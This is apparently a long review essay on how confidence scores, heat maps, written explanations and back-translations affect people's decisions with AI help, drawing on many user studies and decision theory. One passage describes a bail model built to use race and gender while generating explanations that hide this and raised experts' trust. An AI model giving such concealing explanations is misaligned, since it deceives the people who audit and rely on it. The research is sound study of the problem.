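*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that a calibrated score may not serve even a perfectly rational user well. People naturally take a higher score as stronger evidence. If the score doesn't fit what they already know, every decision rule that treats scores this way can fall short of the best possible rule.

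An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI gives 100 X-rays a 60% chance of showing a fracture and another 100 an 80% chance. A doctor has already looked at all of them and formed an opinion. The table gives the number of actual fractures:

| | AI score 60% | AI score 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects a fracture | 30 of 50 | 72 of 80 |
| Doctor doubts it | 30 of 50 | 8 of 20 |
| All X-rays | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

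The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. But when the doctor doubts that there is a fracture, a fracture is less likely if the AI's score is 80% than if it is 60%. This might happen if the AI gives high scores to growth plates, the gaps near the ends of children's bones, and the doctor recognises them as normal.

Using the score, the doctor could be right on at most 42 of the 70 doubtful X-rays, by diagnosing a fracture at 60% but not at 80%. No sensible person would read a score that way. If a higher score can never count against a fracture, the doctor does best by diagnosing one every time, which is right 38 times.

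The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. For the doubtful X-rays, the display would then show 60% and 40% instead of 60% and 80%, and for the others it would show 60% and 90%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this fit between scores and the user's confidence human alignment. They proved that when scores have it, people who trust higher scores more can make nearly optimal decisions. They found violations of alignment in three of Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, which involved art, sarcasm and census data. People's confidence rose more when the AI's confidence was higher, as the theory assumes. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) builds on this work and, as its title states, links alignment to how useful the AI's help is.

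A team can test for alignment offline only if its labelled data include the judgements users made before they saw the score. Collecting these judgements takes more work than an ordinary calibration test but less than a full user study. To show the adjusted scores, the product would also have to ask users for their opinion first, which many would find tedious in everyday use.

### An experiment that could settle the question

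Researchers could settle much of this by testing many signals of varied offline quality on the same task with similar users. With four signals, calibration would have to explain about 90% of the variance in user accuracy for the result to be statistically significant, but with 12 it would have to explain only about a third.

The image study would be a good starting point because it already has labelled answers, a placebo and a single label for every score. Researchers could weaken a real score in steps by mixing in random numbers, which would lower its discrimination. They could also stretch or shift its values without changing their order, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, which would change only its calibration. They should include commonsense plausibility too, because the two explanations predict very different results for it.

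Each condition would need more participants. With 300 judgements per condition, the standard error was about three points, a third of the gap between the best and worst of the four scores. Collecting 1,200 judgements per condition would halve the standard error. He and colleagues paid participants about 31 cents per judgement, so 12 conditions of that size would cost roughly $4,400.

The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment on a task where users know things the AI does not. The income studies suggest that the same score can help people who have knowledge to add but not people who don't. If offline scores predicted decisions on only one of the two tasks, a team would have to find out where its users outperform the model before relying on an offline ranking.

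## Is an untested signal worse than no signal?

Whether an untested signal is worse than no signal depends on what a test would have found. Suppose a translation product marks some words in red, and nobody has checked the marks. They may be uninformative, falling on good and bad words alike. They may be misleading, for instance by flagging rare but correct words and missing wrong numbers. Or they may be weak but accurately labeled, catching a few real errors among many false alarms, with a notice telling users this. Each possibility needs its own comparison with a translation shown without marks, but people who argue about untested signals often use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

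Some arithmetic helps to keep them apart. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people accept a share $r$ of its right outputs and $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{decision accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

An uninformative signal looks the same beside right and wrong outputs, so it should move $r$ and $w$ by about the same amount, $\delta$, unless it changes how carefully people read. Accuracy would then change by $(2a-1)\,\delta$. A misleading signal narrows the gap between $r$ and $w$, and an accurate one widens it.

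In many experiments, half of the outputs are wrong, so $2a-1$ is zero and an uninformative signal can change people's behaviour a lot without changing their accuracy. In a product that is right 90% of the time, if the same signal raised acceptance by 5 percentage points, it would raise accuracy by 4 points. It would still do harm overall if accepting a wrong output did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

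### Empty reasons and random numbers

In a classic experiment on uninformative reasons, Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) had people ask to go ahead of someone who was about to use a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% agreed when they heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94% agreed when they heard a real reason. When the request was for 20 copies, however, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard a real one.

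Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people in a laboratory used a nutrition recommender that gave either no explanations, real explanations or empty ones. They reported trusting it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study was small and relied on what people reported, so it doesn't show that they would have followed bad dietary advice. The photocopier result also suggests that people may examine a reason more closely when more is at stake.

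Random signals can make people rely on an AI less or more. In the study by He and colleagues, random numbers made people more hesitant about right and wrong answers alike, as expected from the arithmetic. In Lai and Tan's hotel study, a random heat map made people follow the AI more often. Perhaps a percentage reminds people that the AI can be wrong, while a heat map looks like evidence that it has done its work. People responded to both of these meaningless signals, and to the arbitrary confidence labels in Warren and colleagues' study.

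### Explanations that hide a fault

In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They then generated explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors, such as earlier failures to appear in court. This is possible when factors are correlated, because a rule based on one can reproduce many of the decisions based on another. In a study with people who knew the field, the misleading explanations raised trust in the model 9.8-fold.

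A team that checked only how often the explanation's rule agreed with the model's decisions would have approved these explanations. Changing a defendant's race and rerunning the model would have shown that they were misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive, but a team could produce similarly misleading explanations by accident if it generated several for each decision and kept the ones that test users found most reasonable.

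When users notice that an explanation is wrong, they can end up relying too little on a good system. *What did my car say* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 participants, tested errors in a self-driving car's explanations of its actions. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving, although the car drove identically in every version. A passenger can check the explanation against the road, but a bail official can't see that a model used the defendant's race, so a wrong explanation can lead the official to rely too much on a bad model.

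### Heat maps for a biased model

In the largest of the older experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. The experiment did not test whether explanations do harm, although it is often cited as evidence that they do.

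| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The biased predictions lowered accuracy substantially, and the heat maps had no clear effect on that loss. Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 points higher with heat maps than without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps might have made accuracy slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss.

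These heat maps were also not misleading. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith's article for the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The maps showed the fault, but clinicians failed to act on it. Sarah Jabbour, the study's lead author, told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

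The trial therefore compared a genuine signal with no signal, and it found no evidence that the signal made decisions worse. The danger is that a hospital relying on the heat maps might approve a model after less testing, believing that clinicians would catch its mistakes.

### Written reasons from language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers even when nobody asks, so written explanations are probably the untested signal that people see most often. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the model's explanations. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, especially when the explanations were long.

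The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that an imperfect signal can be better than the default if it reflects the model's internal confidence. The improvement depended on the internal measure being somewhat informative, which a team would have to establish first.

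In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how several features of chatbot answers affected reliance in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A team that made its model's explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate could therefore remove one of the few clues users have that an answer is wrong.

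Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations of varying persuasiveness made people follow the AI more often, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so rushing alone does not explain the extra reliance.

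iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions when shown alone. Recommendations with written reasons did not, although evaluators followed them more often and were less likely to challenge wrong ones. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, on the other hand, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

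### A finding that changed between versions

Changes to a paper by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with claims of harm. The first version, posted in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*, stated that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on visual puzzles. However, its statistical result for error recovery repeated the one for accuracy. The August revision, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports that the difference in error recovery was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

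A result of 0.055 is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't prove that explanations are harmless. The paper's other data on these puzzles show little sign of harm. In one of its studies, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and then saw an explanation. The analysis covered the 206 cases in which the student had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong in these cases, students were right 33.7% of the time both after seeing the prediction and after seeing the explanation. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

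On law school admission questions, the result was the opposite of the April headline finding. Eighty students answered ten questions with an AI that was wrong on four of them. Those who saw a language model's explanations had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors, ahead of those who saw expert-written explanations or the model's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare the two directly, whereas they have to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

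The probabilities were also a poor signal on the law questions, because the model often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. On the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, people who saw them recovered from the most errors, but the difference was not significant. The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered. But a team that had read only the April version might have removed explanations from a product where they help.

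### Scores for answers, steps and words

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so some products show confidence for parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to do this. In the study, 192 American adults who did not work in medical jobs each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

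One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model. A third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model gave them.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decision accuracy |
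|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shaded words significantly raised agreement with the AI. They raised acceptance of right answers by 5.9 points and of wrong answers by 5.6, as expected from a signal with no useful information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured readers, who may see a few red words and conclude that the rest of the sentence is sound. But a model can give a word a low probability because another word would have done as well, and it can give a high probability to a false statement.

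Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but that result depends on half of the answers being wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates in a product that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 84% with shaded words and 79% with no signal. Whether the shading counts as harmful would then depend on how much damage the extra wrong answers people accept would do.

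The results for the single score were the most worrying, because people who saw it accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 31 points to 21.5. A misleading signal would have this effect, but chance could also explain it. Even if all the judgements were independent, the standard error of that change would be about 6.5 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

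People who saw a score for each argument checked less than people who saw nothing. They clicked about 0.32 links per question, compared with 0.56, and made 0.25 searches, compared with 0.34. The paper treats these as yes-or-no outcomes, but they appear to be averages, because one of its intervals for link clicks goes above 100%. This suggests that a detailed display can replace independent checking.

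The warning is less alarming when the results are split by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, this group searched the web about as often as people who saw nothing. Most of the drop in searches came on questions where the AI was right. The group clicked fewer links on both kinds of question, but accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers. They were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25. Checking less did no visible harm on these eight questions, but it could in a product whose links would have led users to the correct answer.

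This experiment does not establish whether the scores were uninformative or merely weak. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to imitate current products, so they chose methods in common use and did not measure how accurate the scores were. Some participants complained that the certainty did not always match the quality of the answers. The three displays differed in design as well as level of detail, so the diagram itself may have discouraged people from checking. A group shown the same diagram with shuffled percentages would have helped separate these explanations.

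### What people infer from a plain answer

A strong argument for showing signals anyway is that users form an impression of the AI's confidence even when the product shows no signal, and that impression may be worse than an imperfect score.

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this in seven experiments. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated faster choices as more confident. The researchers generated the person's and the robot's behaviour in the same way, but participants gave the robot an average rating of 54.2 and the person 45.7.

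The difference remained when the researchers called the robot a computer algorithm, and when participants judged which of two countries had the larger population. In another experiment, participants made their own choice about the striped pattern and then received advice. When the advice disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm. There was no overall difference when participants named the emotion on a face, which people may not expect computers to do well.

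The last experiment identified one cause, which was the algorithm's past accuracy. Participants first watched two algorithms, one that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). So a chatbot that has answered a user's cooking questions well might seem confident when the user asks about a drug, even if it has little basis for its answer.

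These were simple choices by robots and algorithms, and a chatbot's wording gives people much more to judge by. The effect of speed may also differ with chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which people rated identical chatbot answers more favourably after waiting nine or 20 seconds than after two. They took the pause as a sign of thought, although it did not change how they used the chatbot. A quick answer can seem confident and a slow one careful, whether or not the answer is right.

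A plain answer can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People were evidently following wrong advice. A better AI would not lower accuracy in this way, but it might suppress doubt just as much.

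This is a good argument against assuming that showing no signal is safe, but a weaker one for showing any particular signal. If users overestimate an AI, a random score might reduce their trust in all its answers, but so would a fixed sentence stating how often the AI is wrong. The fixed sentence would at least be true, and it would not imply that the product had information about the particular answer on the screen.

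### The harmful signals and a trial for the rest

The clearest evidence of harm concerns explanations that give acceptable reasons for a decision the model made on other grounds. These explanations greatly increased trust in an untrustworthy model, and users had no way to notice. This evidence is about trust rather than decisions, but it is hard to think of a product in which such an explanation would be better than none.

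In several experiments, fluent written reasons made people accept more wrong answers, usually along with more right ones. They are a bad default where a wrong answer can injure someone and the user can't check the reasoning. The results on law questions show that they can help when the user can check it.

The experiments have shown neither that confidence scores, highlights and heat maps of unknown quality lead to worse decisions than no signal, nor that they are safe. Most of the studies had too few participants to detect a moderate effect, and the equal split between right and wrong answers hides any harm or benefit from users trusting the model more or less overall.

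A trial with four groups could answer this question for a given signal. One group would see the AI's answers alone, and a second would also see the product's signals. A third would see the answers with the same signals shuffled between them, as a placebo, and a fourth would see the answers with a fixed statement of the AI's overall accuracy. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether an uninformative version of the signal is worse than no signal.

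Shuffling is easy for scores but harder for explanations, since a reason copied from another question would look absurd. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one solution, in which researchers shuffled the patient features in an explanation and the contributions assigned to them, and experts checked that the result did not accidentally describe a plausible rare case. The doctors who saw these explanations did not know they were faulty. For prose, the closest equivalent is probably an explanation as long as the real one that restates the answer without giving a reason.

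The trial would have to be much larger than most of those above. It would need about 1,570 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, from about 50%, in how often people accept wrong answers. If each person judges four wrong answers, and those judgements are as closely related as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed in planning their study, that means about 630 people per group instead of their 48. At the rate they paid, paying all four groups would cost about $12,000.

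It should also last long enough for people to learn from their mistakes. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, the robot's advantage in perceived confidence shrank as people watched more choices. Users may therefore gradually discount a bad signal if they find out which answers were wrong. Half of each group could receive that feedback and half could receive none, as is usual for users of a translation product. If bad signals lost their influence only with feedback, an untested score would be a smaller risk in a weather app, where users can see whether the forecast was right, than in a translator.

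## Which measure suits which user?

A hospital and a software company could test the same signal in the same way and reach opposite decisions about whether to show it to users. The hospital needs to know how many dangerous outputs its staff would catch, while the company may care more about how much time its programmers would save. Some researchers conclude that each use needs its own measures. Others want a standard set, because results are hard to compare when every team measures differently.

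### What people want from an explanation

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities of an explanation matter for which purpose. From earlier research they compiled 12 qualities and six purposes, such as auditing a model or making a decision with its help. Thirty-five experts on explainable AI rated the importance of each quality from 1 to 5, each for one of five applications, including hiring and medical diagnosis. Thirty-two crowd workers who owned financial assets did the same for an investment adviser, after training on what each quality meant. These are some of the combined averages:

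| Quality of the explanation | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Shows the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Consistent across similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

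Completeness mattered nearly a full point more to auditors than to people making decisions. The experts' priorities varied with the purpose but not with the application, so a doctor and a recruiter who both need help with a decision may want similar explanations. The evidence that purpose affects priorities is modest (p = 0.038). The top three rows also stay above 4 throughout, which is a fair argument for a standard set of measures.

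The experts' ratings did not always match what users wanted. The crowd workers rated explanations tailored to the individual 4.28 on average for judging what an AI can do, while the experts rated them 3.63.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A team would score its explanation on each quality, multiply each score by that quality's rating for the explanation's purpose, and add up the results. Suppose one explanation is easy to understand and shows uncertainty, while another is consistent and complete. If each gets 1 for its two strengths and 0 for the rest, the first scores higher for decisions (8.38 to 7.22) and the second for audits (8.25 to 7.66). But with a sum, a false explanation can make up for it by being clear, so a team would do better to set a minimum for faithfulness first. The weights are also opinions, and in the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues,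 people preferred the explanations that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### The case for common benchmarks

Supporters of common measures can point to disorder in the field. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed 11 surveys and reported that researchers use one name for different measures and different names for the same one. A team that can choose measures to suit its own users can also pick ones that make its product look good.

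*OpenXAI* (2022) provides common datasets, measures and leaderboards for methods that explain a model after the fact. Automatic measures are easy to repeat, while Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background. When an explanation looks strange, people also can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

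These are good reasons for researchers to use common tests when comparing two ways of making heat maps, but weaker reasons for a product team, because leaderboard scores don't account for who will read the heat map or what that person will do next. Leaderboards can also become targets. Schuff and colleagues suspected this had happened with HotpotQA.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard way to report measures instead of a standard measure. Anyone who introduces a measure would fill in a card stating what it is meant to capture, whether people took part in testing it, what it assumes, when it fails and how someone could game it. Their worked example is a deletion test for heat maps, on which a method could get a misleadingly good score by picking pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The card covers intended use only where two measures conflict. A product team would need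 to add the user, the decision and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Three experiments with translation users

Translation is a good test of whether one measure can serve everyone, because researchers have tried similar signals on different people. Ki and colleagues had 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish judge 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which were safe to share. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer first, once unaided and again with one of four signals.

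| Signal | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Rated helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

People made significantly better decisions after seeing any of the signals except the highlights than they had at first. The question-and-answer table did significantly better than the highlights and the written explanations, but not significantly better than back-translation. Helpfulness ratings would not have shown this, because three of the signals tied on them.

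The highlights marked Spanish words that participants could not read. The explanations were in English, but participants could not check whether they were true, which may be why the explanations led them to abandon more correct decisions than the other aids did. Back-translation and the question-and-answer table gave participants two pieces of English that they could compare themselves.

Language can't be the whole reason the highlights failed, though, because the estimator behind them also misses many errors. In the earlier experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the highlights marked words in the user's own English text and still didn't help, but that estimator was also weak. The newer study may also have favoured back-translation. It used planted errors that changed the meaning, and a second translation is less likely to hide these than a clumsy phrase from a real system.

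In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and decided whether to give a patient the Chinese version, which was real output from Google Translate. They first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate in words, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source", and 35 saw a back-translation.

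The main measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, adds the physician's confidence to the score for a right decision and subtracts it for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. Quality estimates raised this score significantly, while back-translation made no significant difference. But physicians with back-translation caught far more of the dangerous errors. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, 91% of physicians with back-translation made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with quality estimates. For antibiotic doses, the figures were 94% and 53%.

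Errors in the estimates probably explain this gap. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to pose at least a moderate clinical risk. The estimator gave only two of these its lowest label, and it labelled both translations in the second-highest risk category as retaining most of the meaning. It gave the lowest label to the one life-threatening translation, and 80% of the physicians who saw that label withheld the translation. Physicians seem to have followed the labels, which were right often enough to help overall but wrong on some of the riskiest translations.

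Physicians with estimates did better on the good translations, and those with back-translation did better on the bad ones. Confidence-weighted accuracy gives equal weight to withholding a sound instruction and handing over a harmful one, so the estimates scored higher on it. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent harm would choose back-translation. The physicians would probably have chosen the estimates, because they reported more confidence in them (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation).

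Zouhar and colleagues instead asked 52 people, nearly all of them native English speakers, to write requests for web forms, such as a note to a hotel, which a machine translated into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword the English until they were satisfied. Back-translation raised their confidence in the result by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers' ratings of the final translation's quality rose by less than 0.1 points, which was not significant.

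The drafts show why rewording achieved so little. When people who had only back-translation changed their text, the translation matched their English better, by 0.33 points, but their new English was a worse match for the request they were supposed to make, by 0.24 points. One person changed "expired" to "out of date" for an identity document, and the Czech translation then meant that the document was obsolete. Back-translation helped people see whether the machine had translated their words, but they gave up some of their original meaning to get a better match.

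The three experiments are consistent with one another. Back-translation helps someone decide whether to send a fixed text, because it gives them something to compare with the original. It is less useful for improving a text, especially when most translations are already good, as they were here. Measuring only confidence would have suggested that back-translation worked for the writers and failed for the physicians, roughly the reverse of what happened.

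Back-translation can't help people who receive a translation from a language they don't know, because it only produces more text in that language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 452 museum visitors read messages translated from Spanish and choose which of two pictures matched each one. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate faulty translations as worse than correct ones, even when the English was visibly odd. Many relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they assumed the translations were correct.

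### What a score is worth when errors have a price

A team can put these differences into numbers by estimating what each mistake costs. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 and always finds and fixes any error, and that accepting a wrong answer costs $L$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so a person should check it when

$$(1-p)\,L>1$$

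Score B, the overconfident score from the support assistant example, gave 0.99 to 50 answers, of which 48 were right, and 0.80 to another 50, of which 22 were right. Recalibration changed these scores to 0.96 and 0.44. Without a score, a person can check all 100 answers, for a loss of 100, or accept them all, for a loss of $30L$.

If an error costs 10, checking everything is the cheaper of the two. With the recalibrated score, the person accepts the better half, where two errors cost 20, and checks the other half for 50. The total is 70, a saving of 30. The same calculation for other costs gives these totals per 100 answers:

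| Cost of an accepted error | No score | Uncalibrated score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

If an error is only 1.5 times as bad as having to check an answer, the score doesn't help, because errors do too little harm to justify checking even the worse half. If an error is 50 times as bad, the recalibrated score doesn't help either, because even the better half is worth checking. That half still contains two errors, and accepting them would be as bad as doing 100 checks, while finding them takes only 50. Someone with that much at stake needs a score that can pick out answers with an error rate below 2%.

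Score B has a calibration error of 0.195, and how much that matters depends on how much the user loses from each wrong answer. When the loss is 3, the uncalibrated score of 0.80 implies an average loss of 0.6 per answer, so the user accepts answers that actually lose 1.68 each. Recalibration cuts the total loss by 34, from 90 to 56. When the loss is 10, the user makes the same decisions with either version, so recalibration makes no difference to the total. When the loss is 50, the user of the uncalibrated score sees a stated error rate of 1% and accepts the better half of the answers without checking, which raises the total by 50, to 150.

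The calculation also assumes that the person can check. If a check finds only a share $d$ of the errors, it is worth making when

$$d\,(1-p)\,L>1$$

With $L=10$ and $d=0.1$, no answer in the example is worth checking, so the recalibrated score saves nothing. An English speaker looking at highlighted Spanish words is in roughly this position. A confidence score helps people decide when to check, but a back-translation gives them a way to check, which raises $d$. A lay user may therefore need the back-translation first. A professional translator can already check everything, and so gains more from a score that saves time.

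### The value of a signal in decision theory

Decision theorists call the best possible saving from a signal its value of information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations. If $R_V$ is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees signal $V$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average payoff of one who knows only how common each outcome is, then

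$$\Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing$$

With costs as negative payoffs, the recalibrated score at $L=10$ gives $-70-(-100)=30$, as before.

An ideal decision-maker provably gains nothing from an explanation computed only from the model's prediction and input that the person can already see. Such explanations can therefore help only people who can't extract all the information from what they see. A back-translation of Spanish text, for example, adds little for a fluent Spanish reader with unlimited time, but a great deal for someone who sees the same text and can't read it.

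Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest that a team take three steps. The team first calculates how much anyone could gain on the task by using all the available information. It then collects decisions that people make without the explanation and calculates how much the explanation could add to what those decisions already reflect. Finally, it runs a randomised experiment to measure how much people actually gain.

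The method has been tried on two older studies. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, people's own judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left a lot for explanations to add. Similar examples and heat maps raised accuracy by 8 and 10 percentage points. In Bansal and colleagues' study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, and accuracy changed by between −2 and 1 points. A pilot without explanations could have predicted this. The method is less successful at explaining why random heat maps also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points. They probably made people follow the model, which was more accurate than they were, more often.

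People may fail to use a valuable signal. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that on one task the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People who saw the predictions reached only about 30%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that benchmarks measure the value of an AI's signal alone, whereas a team needs to know its value when combined with the user's own information.

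Decision theory also provides the best argument for a common measure. The losses of 34, 0 and 50 from the uncalibrated score are examples of *swap regret*, the amount a person could have saved by consistently responding differently to a given score. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the gain from recalibrating the score. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses this idea to define calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret that a score could cause in any decision with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that if this loss is low, swap regret is low for every such decision. A developer could therefore make a score safe to take at face value without knowing who will use it.

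That guarantee is useful for a company that sells one score to both hospitals and travel agencies. But it covers only people who decide from the score alone, and it doesn't make the score informative. Score A, which was 0.70 for every answer, has no calibration decision loss but also has no value to any user. It may be most sensible for the seller to report calibration and discrimination in a standard form, and for each buyer to work out the score's value from its own costs and its own users' decisions.

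### Seven users and their measures

Programmers can usually check an output by reading or running it, so a signal has to show them where to look. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers used a code completion tool that highlighted uncertain pieces of code. Highlighting code the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing, but highlighting code a programmer would probably edit led to faster work and more targeted edits. The tool completed short pieces of code, so the result may not apply to agents that write whole programs.

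*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, notes that blind people who use AI to describe images can't independently confirm a description. They have partial checks, such as touch, a sighted helper or a second AI tool. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) extended the last of these checks by showing users how several descriptions of the same image differed. This made them 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than a single description did, although comparing descriptions can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. It also made the descriptions seem less reliable overall, so a team should check that users don't start to reject true claims.

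Studies support only parts of the table below. The last column separates what researchers tested from what is inferred.

| User and decision | What the person can verify | Costly error | Main measure | Misleading measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader: act on a translation or get help | Whether it makes sense, but not the original | Acting on a fluent mistranslation | Share of wrong translations acted on | How fluent it seems | Problem shown by Xiao and colleagues; measure inferred |
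| Professional editor: which words to correct | Everything, against the original | Missing a serious error | Serious errors corrected, and time taken | Overlap with ordinary edits | *QE4PE* |
| Clinician: hand over translated instructions or not | The original and a back-translation | Giving a patient harmful instructions | Share of harmful translations withheld | Accuracy that counts all errors equally | Mehandru and colleagues |
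| Programmer: which code to keep | The code, by reading and running it | Keeping a hidden bug | Time to reach correct code | Agreement with the model's probabilities | *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* for time; cost of bugs inferred |
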